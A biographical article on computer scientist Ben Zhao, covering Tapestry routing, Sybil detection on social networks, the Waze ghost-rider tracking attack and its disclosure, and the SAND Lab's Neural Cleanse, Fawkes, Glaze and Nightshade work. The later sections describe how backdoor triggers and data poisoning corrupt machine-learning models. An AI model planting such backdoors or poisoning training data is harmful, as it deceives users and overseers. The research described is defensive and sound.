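# Ben Y. Zhao: a career from Berkeley distributed systems to the University of Chicago's SAND Lab

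## Yale, Berkeley and the Tapestry network, 1997–2004

Ben Y. Zhao is the Neubauer Professor of Computer Science at the University of Chicago, where he and Heather Zheng direct the SAND Lab (now short for Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data). The public knows him for Glaze and Nightshade, programs that artists use against AI image generators. He spent seven years as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, and thirteen on the faculty of UC Santa Barbara before moving to Chicago in July 2017. Over that time, his research moved from peer-to-peer networks to online social networks and wireless systems, and then to the security of machine learning. His University of Chicago profile says he changed subjects by following his own interests.

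According to his curriculum vitae, Zhao received a bachelor's degree in computer science from Yale in May 1997 and began research at Berkeley that August. He completed a master's degree in December 2000 and a doctorate in August 2004. The title page of his dissertation, submitted under the name Yanbin Zhao, is dated "Fall 2004". His advisers, John Kubiatowicz and Anthony Joseph, co-chaired the committee. Ion Stoica, another member, was first author on the paper about Chord, one of the main rivals to the Tapestry system that Zhao was defending.

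That system was Tapestry, a way for very large numbers of computers to find one another's data with no central index.

### The search problem around 2000

In a peer-to-peer network, the users' own computers store data and pass messages, with no central server. These networks were appealing mostly because they saved money. A company that serves files from its own machines has to buy more of them as its audience grows, whereas each new user of a peer-to-peer network adds some storage and bandwidth. However, it is hard to find data in such a network.

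Napster was only partly peer-to-peer. The music files sat on users' machines, but central directory servers recorded who had what. In his dissertation, *Decentralized Object Location and Routing*, Zhao (2004) notes that those servers were expensive to run and gave opponents a target for the lawsuits that ended the service. Gnutella had no central directory. Each client sent its queries to its neighbors, which passed them on to theirs, and a counter stopped each query after a set number of hops to avoid swamping the network. A search therefore covered only part of the network and could miss a file on a working machine a few hops further out. Raising the hop limit found more files but multiplied the traffic.

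For popular songs this hardly mattered, because there were many copies. Zhao compares such systems to searching a haystack, where hay is easy to find but a needle is not. A file system has to find the needle, because a user wants her own document back even if only one copy exists.

A structured overlay is a peer-to-peer network built on top of the Internet, with fixed rules about which machines link to which, so that a search reaches any item in few steps. Tapestry, Chord, Pastry and CAN (Content-Addressable Network) are four early designs from 2001. In all four, each machine, or node, has a name drawn more or less at random from a huge range, and each hop brings a message closer to its target's name. Chord arranges the names in a circle, and each node keeps pointers to others at distances that double each time. CAN treats names as points in a space of several dimensions, and each node links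 only to its immediate neighbors. Pastry and Tapestry match names digit by digit.

Tapestry, like Pastry, filled its routing tables with nearby machines wherever its rules left a choice. Chord and CAN built their links without regard to physical distance, so a single hop could cross the whole network even when the sender and receiver were close together.

The other was about who decides where data is stored. Chord, Pastry and CAN generally offered a distributed hash table, in which the network copies a file and places the copies on nodes whose names are close to the file's name. Those nodes could be anywhere in the world. Tapestry stored only pointers and let the application decide how many copies to make and where to put them. In simulations with clients clustered in one region and a single copy of the data, Zhao found that this freedom cut access time by a factor of four to eight. He acknowledged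 that the comparison assumes the application knows where its clients are, but considered this reasonable because researchers in web caching and file systems were already working on the placement problem.

Greg Plaxton, Rajmohan Rajaraman and Andréa Richa had published the digit-matching idea in 1997, before any of these systems existed, and Zhao credits Satish Rao with pointing him and Kubiatowicz to it. Zhao, Kubiatowicz and Joseph (2001) explained in *Tapestry*, the first report on the new system, why the original scheme could not run on the real Internet. It assumed a fixed set of machines. Deciding which node was responsible for which object required knowledge of the entire membership, and if that node failed, distant users could no longer find the object. Tapestry's main contribution was making the scheme work while machines joined, crashed and left, with no node knowing more than a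 small part of the network.

### Routing one digit at a time

Zhao, Huang and colleagues published the fullest journal account in January 2004, in an article with the same short title as the 2001 report, *Tapestry*. Each node and stored object in Tapestry has a name, a 160-bit number usually written as 40 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F). Nodes and objects share the same range of names, and a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, spreads the names evenly across it.

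Each node keeps a neighbor table arranged in levels. The first level has one entry for each possible first digit. The second level has entries for nodes that share the owner's first digit but differ in the second, and so on. If several nodes qualify for an entry, the table holds the one with the lowest network delay. For example, in the table of node 325AE, the entry for 9 at the fourth level points to the nearest node whose name begins with 3259.

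The standard example uses four-digit names. Node 5230 has a message for node 42AD.

1. Node 5230 looks in the first level of its table and sends the message to a node whose name begins with 4 (4\*\*\*).
2. That node looks in its second level and forwards the message to one beginning with 42 (42\*\*).
3. The next node finds, in its third level, one beginning with 42A (42A\*).
4. The fourth level of that node's table contains 42AD itself.

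No node along the way needs to know the whole route. Each has only to fix one more digit.

If names are written in base β and there are N possible names, a message needs at most log_β N hops, one per digit. For 160-bit names written in hexadecimal, the maximum is log₁₆(2¹⁶⁰) = 160/4 = 40 hops.

The length of the names limits a route to forty hops, but real routes are far shorter. In *Pastry*, Rowstron and Druschel (2001) give an expected route length of five hops in a network of a million nodes with base-16 digits, and seven in a network of a billion. Their design is close enough to Tapestry for the same reasoning to apply. There are 16⁵, or 1,048,576, possible five-digit prefixes, so each matches about one node in a million-node network. After five digits match, there is usually no other candidate left, and the remaining 35 digits require no more hops.

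To estimate bandwidth, Zhao and colleagues imagined a million nodes, each storing a million objects and announcing each object once a day. At 40 messages of 35 bytes per announcement, this came to 1,400 megabytes per node per day, or about 129 kilobits per second. With five hops, it would be roughly 16 kilobits per second. They took the higher figure as a reason not to rely on periodic announcements alone, and added explicit updates for objects that move and nodes that leave.

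Most of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible names belong to no machine, so often no node matches the next digit of a message's destination. Tapestry then tries the next higher digit at the same level, a method called surrogate routing. If no node's name begins with 1234, for example, the message goes to a node whose name begins with 1235, if one exists. A routing table entry stays empty only when no node in the network fits it, so all nodes that share a prefix have the same gaps, and messages sent to the same name reach the same substitute node wherever they start.

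Zhao uses a probability argument to explain why the detour is short. If more than 256 nodes still shared the current prefix, they would almost certainly have filled all 16 entries at the next level; the chance of a gap is below two in a million. An empty entry therefore means that at most 256 candidates remain, and since each hop divides the candidates by about 16, two more hops should complete the route.

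### Publishing and finding object 4378

Tapestry uses the same routes to locate data. Every object has a root, the node where a message addressed to the object's name ends up. In the dissertation's example, no node is named 4378, so the root of object 4378 is node 4377.

Two servers, 39AA and 4228, each hold a copy of object 4378. Each sends a publish message toward the root, and every node on the way stores a small pointer from the object's name to that server. The object does not move. A minimal pointer takes 208 bits, 160 for the object's name and 48 for the server's address and port.

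To find the object, node 197E sends a request toward the same root, and each node on the path checks its pointers before forwarding the request. Node 4361 has a pointer left by server 39AA, so it redirects the request toward that server, and the request never reaches the root. If no node along the way had held a pointer, the root would have provided one.

A request that starts near a copy usually reaches that copy's trail of pointers early. A route depends only on the target's name, and the pool of suitable next nodes shrinks by a factor of 16 with every digit, so the routes of two messages that start close together and have the same target tend to merge after a few hops. A node with pointers to several copies sorts them by delay and sends the request to the nearest.

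The root was still a weak point, as it had been in the 1997 scheme, so Zhao and colleagues gave each object several roots by appending 1, 2, 3 and so on to its name and hashing each result. Servers also repeated their publish messages at intervals, which restored lost pointers and let stale ones expire.

Each entry in a Tapestry node's neighbor table had two backups in case a link broke. Nodes probed their neighbors at short intervals and either switched to a backup or sent a duplicate of the message by a second route. *Exploiting Routing Redundancy Using a Wide-area Overlay* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2002) compared this with the Internet's routing between large networks, which could take 3 to 30 minutes to settle after a fault. The paper's results came from simulation.

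### Tests on PlanetLab and in simulation

By 2004 Tapestry was a working program of about 57,000 lines of Java. Zhao and colleagues tested it on PlanetLab, a research testbed of roughly 100 machines at institutions in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. They also tested it in a simulator that ran up to 1,000 copies on one computer.

In the main PlanetLab test, Zhao and his colleagues spread 400 Tapestry nodes over 62 machines and measured the round-trip time between every pair. They divided each time by the direct ping time between the same two nodes, so a ratio of one would mean that Tapestry added no delay. The median ratio was about three for nearby pairs and fell toward one as distance grew.

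Results over short distances were worse than that summary suggests. A label on the graph records an off-scale point with a median ratio of 25.6 and a 90th percentile of 195, apparently for the closest pairs. The researchers point out that part of this is an artifact of the setup. Six or seven nodes shared each machine and had to wait for the processor, while pings between them took almost no time, which inflates any ratio. But a few extra hops also add proportionally more delay to a short trip, and the researchers found the same weakness when they placed 10,000 objects on a single server at Stanford and had the 399 other nodes request all of them. Over long distances the median ratio stayed below two. They then showed in a simulated network of 1,092 nodes that placing two additional pointers per object close to the server removed much of the variation for local requests.

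In the best-known failure test, a simulation, the researchers started 830 nodes, killed 20% of them (166) simultaneously, waited about 15 minutes and then added 333 new nodes at once. A small fraction of requests failed after each shock, but the success rate soon returned to 100%. In the version that looked up objects, the researchers exempted the servers holding those objects from failure, so the test measured whether the pointers survived but not whether the data would.

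They also simulated constant turnover, with a new node joining every 20 seconds and staying for an average of four minutes, then with both figures halved. The success rate seldom fell below 100%, and then only slightly. But taken at face value, either pair of figures would sustain only about a dozen nodes at a time, so it is unclear how much of the 830-node network was changing.

The researchers also ran the same sequence of mass failure, mass joining and turnover on PlanetLab's real machines as in the simulations, testing only messages to nodes. They saw very short dips in reliability, followed by recovery. This is stronger evidence than the simulations because PlanetLab also lost data and machines for reasons unrelated to the test. Conditions were still favorable, since about two-thirds of the machines were on Internet2, a high-capacity network, and the researchers controlled every Tapestry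 node. The test did not include home users on slow connections or participants acting in bad faith.

### Applications and collaborators

Tapestry was meant as a base for other people to build on, and several did. Bayeux sent one stream, such as a video, to many receivers, and nodes along the way copied it. Mnemosyne was a file system that hid the existence of the files it stored.

SpamWatch let users pool their judgments about junk mail. A user's software reduced each message to a fingerprint of ten numbers computed from stretches of its text, then searched the network for reports of similar messages. Zhao tested the fingerprints on 3,440 altered copies of 39 real spam messages. Requiring three matching numbers caught 97.6% of the copies, and requiring five caught 86.3%. Among about 143 million pairings of a legitimate message with a spam message, four matched on two numbers and none on more.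 He tested the network side only in simulation, with 4,096 nodes. If 10% of users had reported a message, a query limited to two hops found a report about 75% of the time.

Tapestry's largest application was OceanStore, Kubiatowicz's project for a global storage service. OceanStore encoded files into fragments, scattered them over many machines so that no single loss would destroy a file, and used Tapestry to find the fragments. The first OceanStore paper appeared in 2000 at ASPLOS, a conference on computer architecture, programming languages and operating systems, and won the conference's Most Influential Paper award in 2018 (SIGOPS, *ASPLOS Most Influential Paper Award 2018*, 2018). The award was not for Tapestry, whose first report came out a year after the OceanStore paper.

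Twelve people wrote the OceanStore paper. The SIGOPS page omits Westley Weimer, but the University of Chicago article *Group Including Prof. Ben Zhao shares ASPLOS award for most influential paper* lists all twelve. Kubiatowicz comes first and the others follow in alphabetical order, so Zhao's last place doesn't indicate his share of the work. In the same article, Zhao recalled that readers had thought it crazy that anyone would pay a stranger to keep their files. He also said, "We didn't get the economic model right." Paid online storage did become ordinary, but in the data centers of a few large companies, whereas OceanStore's design spread fragments across many independent machines.

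Zhao's curriculum vitae calls him the "principal architect" of Tapestry and a founding member of OceanStore. The University of Chicago's staff profile, *Ben Zhao*, goes further and credits him with creating "the Tapestry distributed hash table", although Zhao argues at length in his dissertation against calling Tapestry a distributed hash table. These descriptions come from Zhao and his employer, but they are consistent with his position as first author of the 2001 report and the 2004 article.

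In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, Zhao calls Tapestry "one giant collaborative effort" and says that it would not exist without the code and help of the original OceanStore group: Sean Rhea, Dennis Geels, Patrick Eaton, Hakim Weatherspoon and Steve Czerwinski. Rhea and Geels also built simulation and measurement tools that Zhao used for several of his published results. Jeremy Stribling tested and debugged the system, and Ling Huang ran many of the large experiments. Kris Hildrum helped design the procedure by which new nodes join and helped prove that it works. This procedure was a major difference between Tapestry and the fixed network of 1997.

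### What the dissertation concedes

In the last chapter, Zhao acknowledges that the group had underestimated the drawbacks of its more elaborate algorithms. Surrogate routing leaves each node responsible for one main block of names plus small, scattered ones, which makes it hard to coordinate several machines joining at once. The group solved that with a locking scheme, but the result was complex to program and hard for outsiders to follow. Chord was simpler, which he considers a key part of its success.

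He also addressed the complaint that hardly anyone used these systems outside research. Security was unresolved, but he thought the deeper reason was that ordinary people had little to gain. File-sharing users put up with poor performance because they got free music, and few were asking for a global file system. The file-sharing program Overnet already ran on a protocol resembling a structured overlay, which suggested to him that the application mattered more than the underlying design.

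Zhao ranks security among the biggest obstacles to adoption. The machines belong to different owners and run different software, so none can assume that another is honest. Attackers can coordinate, while an honest node has only local information. Citing other researchers' work, he writes that it is often "not a question of if good nodes will fall to attackers, but when".

Tapestry spreads responsibility evenly over names, which protects the network only if each participant has roughly one name. In a Sybil attack, which John Douceur described in 2002, one person registers many identities and gains control over a correspondingly large part of the network. As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues adopted a trusted authority to hand out the names. Joining the network would then depend on a central server, though messages could still travel without one.

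## UC Santa Barbara: social networks, fake accounts and a shared lab, 2004–2017

Zhao became an assistant professor at UC Santa Barbara in July 2004, the month before he completed his doctorate. The university promoted him to associate professor in July 2010 and to full professor in July 2014, according to his curriculum vitae.

At first he stayed with structured overlays and the security problem his dissertation had left open. In 2005 he and Lakshmi Ganesh published a paper on identity theft in overlays. The same year, he designed Cashmere, a system for routing messages anonymously, with Antony Rowstron of the rival Pastry project and two others. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Professor Ben Zhao named one of ComputerWorld's Top 40 Innovators Under 40* (2007), he wanted to give users as much anonymity as they chose while protecting the network from misbehaving machines. Anonymity makes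 it harder to identify and exclude those machines.

Most of his early honors were for this work. In 2005 he received a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for young faculty. In 2006 MIT Technology Review put him on its TR35 list of innovators under 35 for overlays that route data efficiently and get around failures quickly. The magazine thought that if he could also make them secure, the result might be practical networks that manage and repair themselves. In 2007 ComputerWorld named him one of its "people to watch" for the same research. The Internet Technical Committee of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, gave him its first Early Career Award in 2014, when he had largely stopped publishing on overlays. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Prof. Ben Zhao receives inaugural Early Career Award*, the committee honored him more broadly, for his contributions to Internet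 research and technology development.

### Heather Zheng and the SAND Lab

Haitao Zheng, who goes by Heather, joined the Santa Barbara faculty in 2005 after working at Bell Labs and Microsoft Research Asia. She works on wireless networking, particularly the sharing of radio spectrum. Regulators license most frequencies to fixed holders, and many sit idle much of the time. Cognitive radios find and use idle frequencies, but several in one place may pick the same one. At Microsoft, Zheng wrote algorithms that let devices negotiate and divide the free spectrum efficiently and fairly. That work put her on the TR35 list a year before Zhao, as Innovators Under 35's *Haitao Zheng* (2005) records.

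By 2006 the two were publishing together on fairness in spectrum sharing. Their work with students on conflict graphs, which show which transmitters would interfere with one another, won the Best Practical Paper award at the SIGMETRICS conference in 2013. They also designed wireless links for data centers. At Santa Barbara they founded the SAND Lab, which then stood for Systems, Algorithms, Networks and Data, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago computer science faculty bring in new expertise* (2017).

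### Listed friends and actual contact

Zhao began studying users as well as networks while still working on peer-to-peer systems. In 2007, he and several co-authors published a study of how people colluded on Maze, a file-sharing network. The rise of Facebook gave him far more behavior to measure, and it was relevant to a problem he already had.

That problem was the Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Other researchers had since proposed SybilGuard, which relied on friendships instead of a central authority like Tapestry's. They reasoned that an attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to one another but will struggle to get real people to befriend them, so the fakes should form a dense cluster with few links to everyone else. This reasoning assumes that a link on a social network reflects a real relationship.

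Wilson, Boe and colleagues (2009), in *User Interactions in Social Networks and their Implications*, checked that assumption on Facebook. At the time, anyone could join one of Facebook's regional networks, whose members could see one another's profiles by default. Zhao's group ran a program that started from 50 users in each of the 22 largest regional networks and followed friend links outward. Between March and May 2008 it collected more than 10 million profiles, about 56% of the users in those networks. The researchers then compared about 940 million friend links with 24 million interactions, which were photo comments and posts on the "Wall", each profile's message board.

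For about 90% of users, a fifth of their friends accounted for 70% of their interactions. Nearly all users interacted with at most 60% of their friends. In a separate month of daily crawls in San Francisco, new friendships made up about 45% of all logged activity and comments only about 10%, so people seemed to be adding friends faster than they could talk to them.

Wilson and colleagues proposed replacing the friend list with an "interaction graph", which keeps a link only if the two people have interacted at least *n* times within a period *t*. Even when a single interaction at any time was enough to keep a link, the graph had fewer highly connected users and longer paths between people. When they simulated SybilGuard and an email filter on both kinds of graph, performance differed significantly. A security system that treats every listed friend as trusted therefore counts too many. The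 researchers acknowledge that wall posts and photo comments are an incomplete record, and friends who only exchanged private messages would appear unconnected.

### Sybil accounts on Renren

In the next study, *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), Yang, Wilson and colleagues looked for behavior that distinguished Sybils from genuine users. Renren, then the largest social network in China with 120 million users, gave them 1,000 known Sybil accounts and 1,000 genuine ones, and volunteers checked all of them by hand.

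On average, people accepted 79% of friend requests from genuine users but only 26% of those from Sybils. Sybils also sent far more requests, and a cutoff of 40 an hour caught about 70% of Sybils and no genuine users. A Sybil's friends were seldom friends with one another. The clustering coefficient, the share of possible links among a user's friends that exist, averaged 0.0386 for genuine users and 0.0006 for Sybils.

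A detector with simple cutoffs on these three measures caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the genuine users. A support vector machine, a standard machine-learning classifier, did about equally well but needed more computing. Half the accounts in the test set were Sybils, which makes any detector look better than it would in real use. On a network of 120 million people, an error rate of 0.5% would mean hundreds of thousands of false alarms. In August 2010 Renren put into service a version that adjusted its cutoffs as it ran, and by February 2011 it had used this version to find and ban about 100,000 accounts.

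Yang and colleagues then added about 560,000 accounts that Renren had caught by older methods and examined the links among all the Sybils. They found almost none of the clustering that SybilGuard and similar defenses rely on. Only 20% of the Sybils (30% in another passage of the paper) were linked to any other Sybil. The largest connected group contained 63,541 accounts, which had 134,941 links to each other and 9.8 million to genuine users, about 73 times as many.

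Even the links between Sybils seemed accidental. They formed at random points in each account's life, whereas an attacker building a cluster on purpose would probably connect the fakes first and approach real users afterward. The researchers traced the links to commercial programs that looked for popular users to befriend. Some Sybils had become popular themselves, so other people's programs picked them.

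A detector that looks for low clustering will tend to find Sybils that do not cluster, but this possible bias probably does not explain the result, because Renren had caught most of the 660,000 accounts before the new detector existed. On Renren, at least, real people did befriend strangers, often ones with attractive profile photos, and that was enough to make the defense fail.

### Paid crowds

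Some fake content comes from real people who are paid to post it. Zhao's group called this "crowdturfing", from crowdsourcing and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and published a first study of it, *Serf and Turf*, in 2012. Paid workers are harder to catch than software because real people run their accounts.

Attackers can also adapt. A Sybil operator who learned of Renren's cutoff could send fewer requests, and a detector's accuracy on old data is a poor guide to how well it will work after such a change. In *Man vs. Machine* (2014), Gang Wang, Tianyi Wang, Zheng and Zhao ran an early test of how well machine-learning detectors of paid workers perform when the people they target change their behavior. Zhao spent much of the following decade on related questions.

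### Ghost riders on Waze

Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013, builds its traffic map from the positions of its users' phones and from drivers' reports of accidents, police cars and road closures. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) showed that Waze could not distinguish a phone in a car from a program on a server.

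They began with emulators, programs that imitate a phone, but a laptop could run only ten at a time. So they worked out how the app communicated with Waze's servers. The traffic was encrypted, but because they controlled the phone, they could make it trust an intermediary computer that decrypted the messages and passed them on. They then wrote short scripts that sent the same messages without a phone. One server ran 1,000 of these "ghost riders" using 2% of its processor.

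On an empty road, a single slow ghost rider was enough to make Waze show a traffic jam. If real drivers were passing at normal speed, the attacker had to outvote them. From experiments with mixed groups of slow and fast cars, the researchers inferred the rule that Waze used:

displayed speed = (speed of larger group × its size + average speed of all cars × size of smaller group) ÷ total number of cars

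The formula's result depends mostly on the speed of the larger group. Suppose three ghosts travel along a highway at 10 mph while two real cars pass at 65. The average speed is 32 mph, but the formula gives (10 × 3 + 32 × 2) ÷ 5 = 18.8 mph, well under the 40 mph at which Waze marked a highway as congested. With two ghosts and three real cars, it gives 56.2 mph, and no jam appears.

The threat to privacy was more serious. Waze displayed nearby drivers on the map, and a client could request the drivers in any rectangle anywhere in the world. The server returned up to 20 of them, chosen at random, each with a position and the time it was recorded. An attacker looking for a particular driver could repeat the request until that driver appeared. The session number changed each time a user restarted the app, but the server also sent the account's creation time, to the second, which served as a permanent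 identifier.

The researchers tested this by simulating drives with their own device while 20 ghost riders searched a six-by-eight-mile area around it. They captured 16 of the 18 positions it reported in downtown Los Angeles and 19 of 20 on Highway 101. Each new position took about 44 seconds to find in the city and 9 on the highway, roughly the difference in time that random sampling would produce. At the measured densities, the search area held about 2,700 Waze users downtown and 130 on the highway, so a single query had less than a 1% chance of including the target in the city and about a 15% chance on the highway.

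The researchers also tracked a member of the team, with his permission, and then Kashmir Hill, a reporter for the news site Fusion (later Splinter), who told them where she would be staying in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Hill wrote in *If you use Waze, hackers can stalk you* that they found her three times over three days, including on a taxi ride to dinner and a bus ride to work, but lost her in the subway.

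Experimenting on a live service could have harmed real drivers. The group created its fake jams on remote roads, mostly between 2 and 5 a.m., and stopped two tests when real users came near. It submitted its plan to the university's ethics board but began work before the board confirmed that the study was exempt from full review. Wang and colleagues argued that leaving millions of people open to tracking would have been worse than running the tests.

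Their proposed defense adapted the idea behind SybilGuard, using physical meetings instead of friendships. When two cars came close, Waze would tell one phone to broadcast a random Wi-Fi network name and ask the other to report it. In road tests this worked 98% of the time at under 80 meters and rarely beyond 140 meters. A ghost rider has no radio, so it could link only to other ghosts or to phones the attacker actually drove around. In a simulation with 10,000 genuine users and 1,000 ghosts, an attacker with one real phone had almost no success at hiding the ghosts, and needed about 500 phones to make the detector no better than guessing. Driving that many phones around a city would be expensive, whereas fake accounts on Renren had easily made real friends. The detector was tested only in simulation because the researchers had no large set of real encounters.

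### The repair

*Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that, before first writing up the work in November 2014, the researchers tried several contacts at Google without reaching the Waze team, until Niels Provos passed the message on. The Waze app later stopped reporting users' positions unless they were driving, and began hiding the start and end of each trip. Accounts of when this happened range from October 2015 to April 2016. Waze presented the change as a way to save energy. The researchers estimated that it cut the location data available to an attacker nearly tenfold, but an attacker could still follow active drivers.

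So the researchers took the story to Fusion, which published it on April 26, 2016. Within a day, Waze responded that Hill had made the tracking much easier by giving the team her location and username, and it announced new safeguards. It had switched off the social features in old versions of the app and disguised the messages between the app and its servers. In Splinter's *Waze comes up with a fix for hack*, Zhao called the fix "cute" but said his team was fairly happy and ready to move on.

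Bolun Wang, a graduate student, got around the fix by decoding the disguised messages in a day, and in May the team tracked Hill again. Waze had also hidden usernames, but the researchers had always tracked users by account creation time instead. After Hill told Waze that the tracking still worked, the company asked to speak to the researchers and then replaced the creation time with a random number, according to Splinter's *The trick that let hackers keep tracking Waze users*. Waze also began to require verification by text message before showing identifiable details of nearby users. The team got past this check with a temporary phone number and reported the workaround.

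Splinter told readers that they could now use the app without fear of malicious tracking. Wang and colleagues were more careful in 2018, writing that following someone from one trip to the next had become very difficult, but that a person driving with the app open could still be tracked.

In 2017 Zhao told the University of Chicago that his group looks for security and privacy problems in live systems that many people use, and often works with the company to fix them. In return, he said, companies help the group answer questions it could not otherwise study. The Renren project fits this description well, since the company supplied data and a live network and got a working detector. Waze cooperated directly only after well over a year of indirect contact and a round of bad press. Zhao, who told Splinter he "was expecting a cease-and-desist from a lawyer," was pleased with how it ended.

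## The University of Chicago and the SAND Lab's research since 2017

Zhao and Zheng moved to Chicago together, and both became Neubauer Professors. The money for the two chairs came from a 2016 gift of $10.5 million from Joseph Neubauer, chairman of the university's board, and his wife, Jeanette Lerman-Neubauer.

In the University of Chicago's announcement, both researchers said a major reason for the move was the chance to work with experts in business, law and medicine. Zheng added that the university was putting new resources into computing and that they wanted to be part of it. The computer science department was growing fast. Blase Ur, who studies passwords and online tracking, had arrived in January 2017, Robert Grossman of the medical faculty took a joint appointment, and three more researchers had agreed to come in 2018.

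The lab kept its old name at first, and the later change from "Systems" to "Security" fits Zhao's research. According to his University of Chicago profile, he turned to the security and privacy of machine learning in 2016, the year before the move.

Zhao and Zheng advise students jointly, and one doctoral student's University of Chicago profile lists both as advisers. Students are first authors of the lab's best-known papers. Shawn Shan worked on all four projects described below and was first author on three. *MIT Technology Review* named him its 2024 Innovator of the Year, according to the Glaze project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*.

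Emily Wenger, who worked on two of the four, is now a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Duke University. According to Duke Today's *What Happens to Human Creativity in the Age of AI* (2026), she and Richard So, a digital humanities professor, lead a student team that studies how generative AI is changing creative work. The team is collecting data on whether musicians' popularity changes after Spotify labels their music as AI-generated.

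### Neural Cleanse: looking for hidden triggers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that deceive or corrupt learning systems, and of defenses against them. One way to corrupt a system is data poisoning, placing altered examples in its training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

A poisoned model may have a backdoor, which means it works normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. In Wang's conference slides, a model reads road signs correctly but classifies a stop sign as "speed limit" if the sign carries the trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the tester does not know what the trigger is.

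*Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues, proposed a way to find such triggers. Its first author, Bolun Wang, was the student who had decoded Waze's disguised messages. For each answer the model can give, the method searches for the smallest pattern that pushes any image toward that answer. Usually the pattern has to cover much of the image. If one answer needs a far smaller pattern than the others, someone has probably planted a backdoor for that answer, and the pattern is a rough copy of the trigger.

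This works best when the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches of this general kind miss other triggers, such as a change in the style of the whole image.

### Fawkes: cloaks for faces

Neural Cleanse treats whoever alters the training data as the attacker. A year later, the lab was itself altering data to protect people from companies that build face-recognition systems from photographs posted online.

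*Fawkes* (2020), by Shan, Wenger and four colleagues, describes a program that "cloaks" a person's photographs before she posts them, making small changes that are hard for people to see. A facial recognition model trained on the cloaked photographs learns false features for her face and then fails to identify her in ordinary pictures. The researchers reported 100% protection against models deployed by Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

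They also warned that Fawkes was not future-proof. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* (2021), Evani Radiya-Dixit, Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr confirmed this by showing that newer recognition models undo the protection. The user cloaks a photograph once, but whoever collected it can keep it for years and try each new model on it.

### Glaze: cloaks for style

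In 2022 artists began writing to Zhao and Zheng for help, as Scientific American reports. They were worried about style mimicry, in which someone tunes an image generator on an artist's work to produce pictures in that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found in *Glaze* that mimicry took as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The researchers joined artists' online meetings and began working with several artists, including the painter Karla Ortiz.

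The Fawkes method failed on art. A face-recognition model represents mainly a person's identity, but an image generator has to represent everything it needs to redraw a picture, and a general-purpose cloak wastes most of its small permitted change on shapes and positions. Glaze therefore first makes a second version of the artwork, with the same subject but in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's. It then looks for the cloak δ that minimizes

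distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

where x is the artwork, Ω(x, T) is the version in target style T, Φ turns a picture into the generator's internal features, and p limits the visible change. The two versions differ mainly in style, so the cloak mainly shifts style. A generator tuned on cloaked pictures learns to associate the artist's name with a blend of her own style and the target.

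In the main test, the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, then a leading open model, on the work of living and historical artists and asked other artists to judge the imitations. The judges rated the protection successful in 93% to 94% of cases, compared with under 5% when the pictures had no cloak. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, the rate was 87%. These results apply to the first version of Glaze and the generators available in early 2023. Of 1,156 artists surveyed, more than 92% were willing to post pictures with the amount of visible change these cloaks caused. The lab released Glaze for free in March 2023 and counted 740,000 downloads by June.

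### Nightshade: raising the price of scraping

Glaze defends one artist's style against people who fine-tune their own copy of an image generator. It does little against a company that trains a new model on hundreds of millions of scraped images. Artists could join opt-out lists or use a site's robots.txt file to tell crawlers what they may collect, but nothing forces a company to comply. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) proposed poisoning images to make unlicensed scraping costly.

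Shan and colleagues noticed that even in a huge training set, few images show any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of nouns each appear with less than 0.04% of the images. To corrupt one word, an attacker only has to outweigh the images that go with it, whereas most researchers had assumed that poisoning a model would take millions of images. Nightshade can take a real photograph of a dog and search for a small change that brings its internal features as close as possible to those of a generated picture of a cat. People still see a dog, and the caption is still "dog", but a model that trains on enough of these pictures learns that dogs look like cats.

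The researchers tested four models on 121 objects and art styles. Fifty poisoned images produced a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 raised it above 84%. Poisoning "dog" also damaged related concepts such as "puppy" and "husky". When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 images each, the model scored worse on standard measures than one from 2017.

The counts are low partly because the experiments were small. For three of the four models, the researchers updated an existing model with 100,000 new images, so 25,000 poisoned images are a large number by comparison. In a model trained from scratch, an attack needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. LAION-Aesthetic contains roughly 624,000 images related to "dragon", so if the same proportion holds at that scale, corrupting that concept would take about 12,500 poisoned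 images. One illustrator could not supply that many, but a film studio or a large group of artists could, and the paper suggests that owners coordinate their targets.

The lab released Nightshade as a separate program from Glaze, and users downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. According to Zhao's own biography for LightBox Expo, users have downloaded the two tools more than 13 million times in total.

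### Attacks on the tools and the lab's replies

Zhao's group had expected attacks and, before releasing Glaze, tested it against the kind of training that had defeated Fawkes. Artists still judged the protection successful in more than 88% of their ratings. Shan and colleagues attributed the difference to what each model produces. A face-recognition model produces a name, which often stays the same when the cloak is weakened. An image generator produces a picture, and even a slight remaining shift in style can spoil the imitation.

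The first serious published attack on Glaze, IMPRESS, appeared in late 2023. It removes the cloak from pictures before anyone trains on them. The IMPRESS team had shared its code with the lab, and Shan, Stanley Wu, Zheng and Zhao answered in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). They objected that IMPRESS relied on automated scores instead of human judges, and found that it had little effect on cloaked work by contemporary artists, as opposed to famous historical artists whose work was already in the generator's training data.

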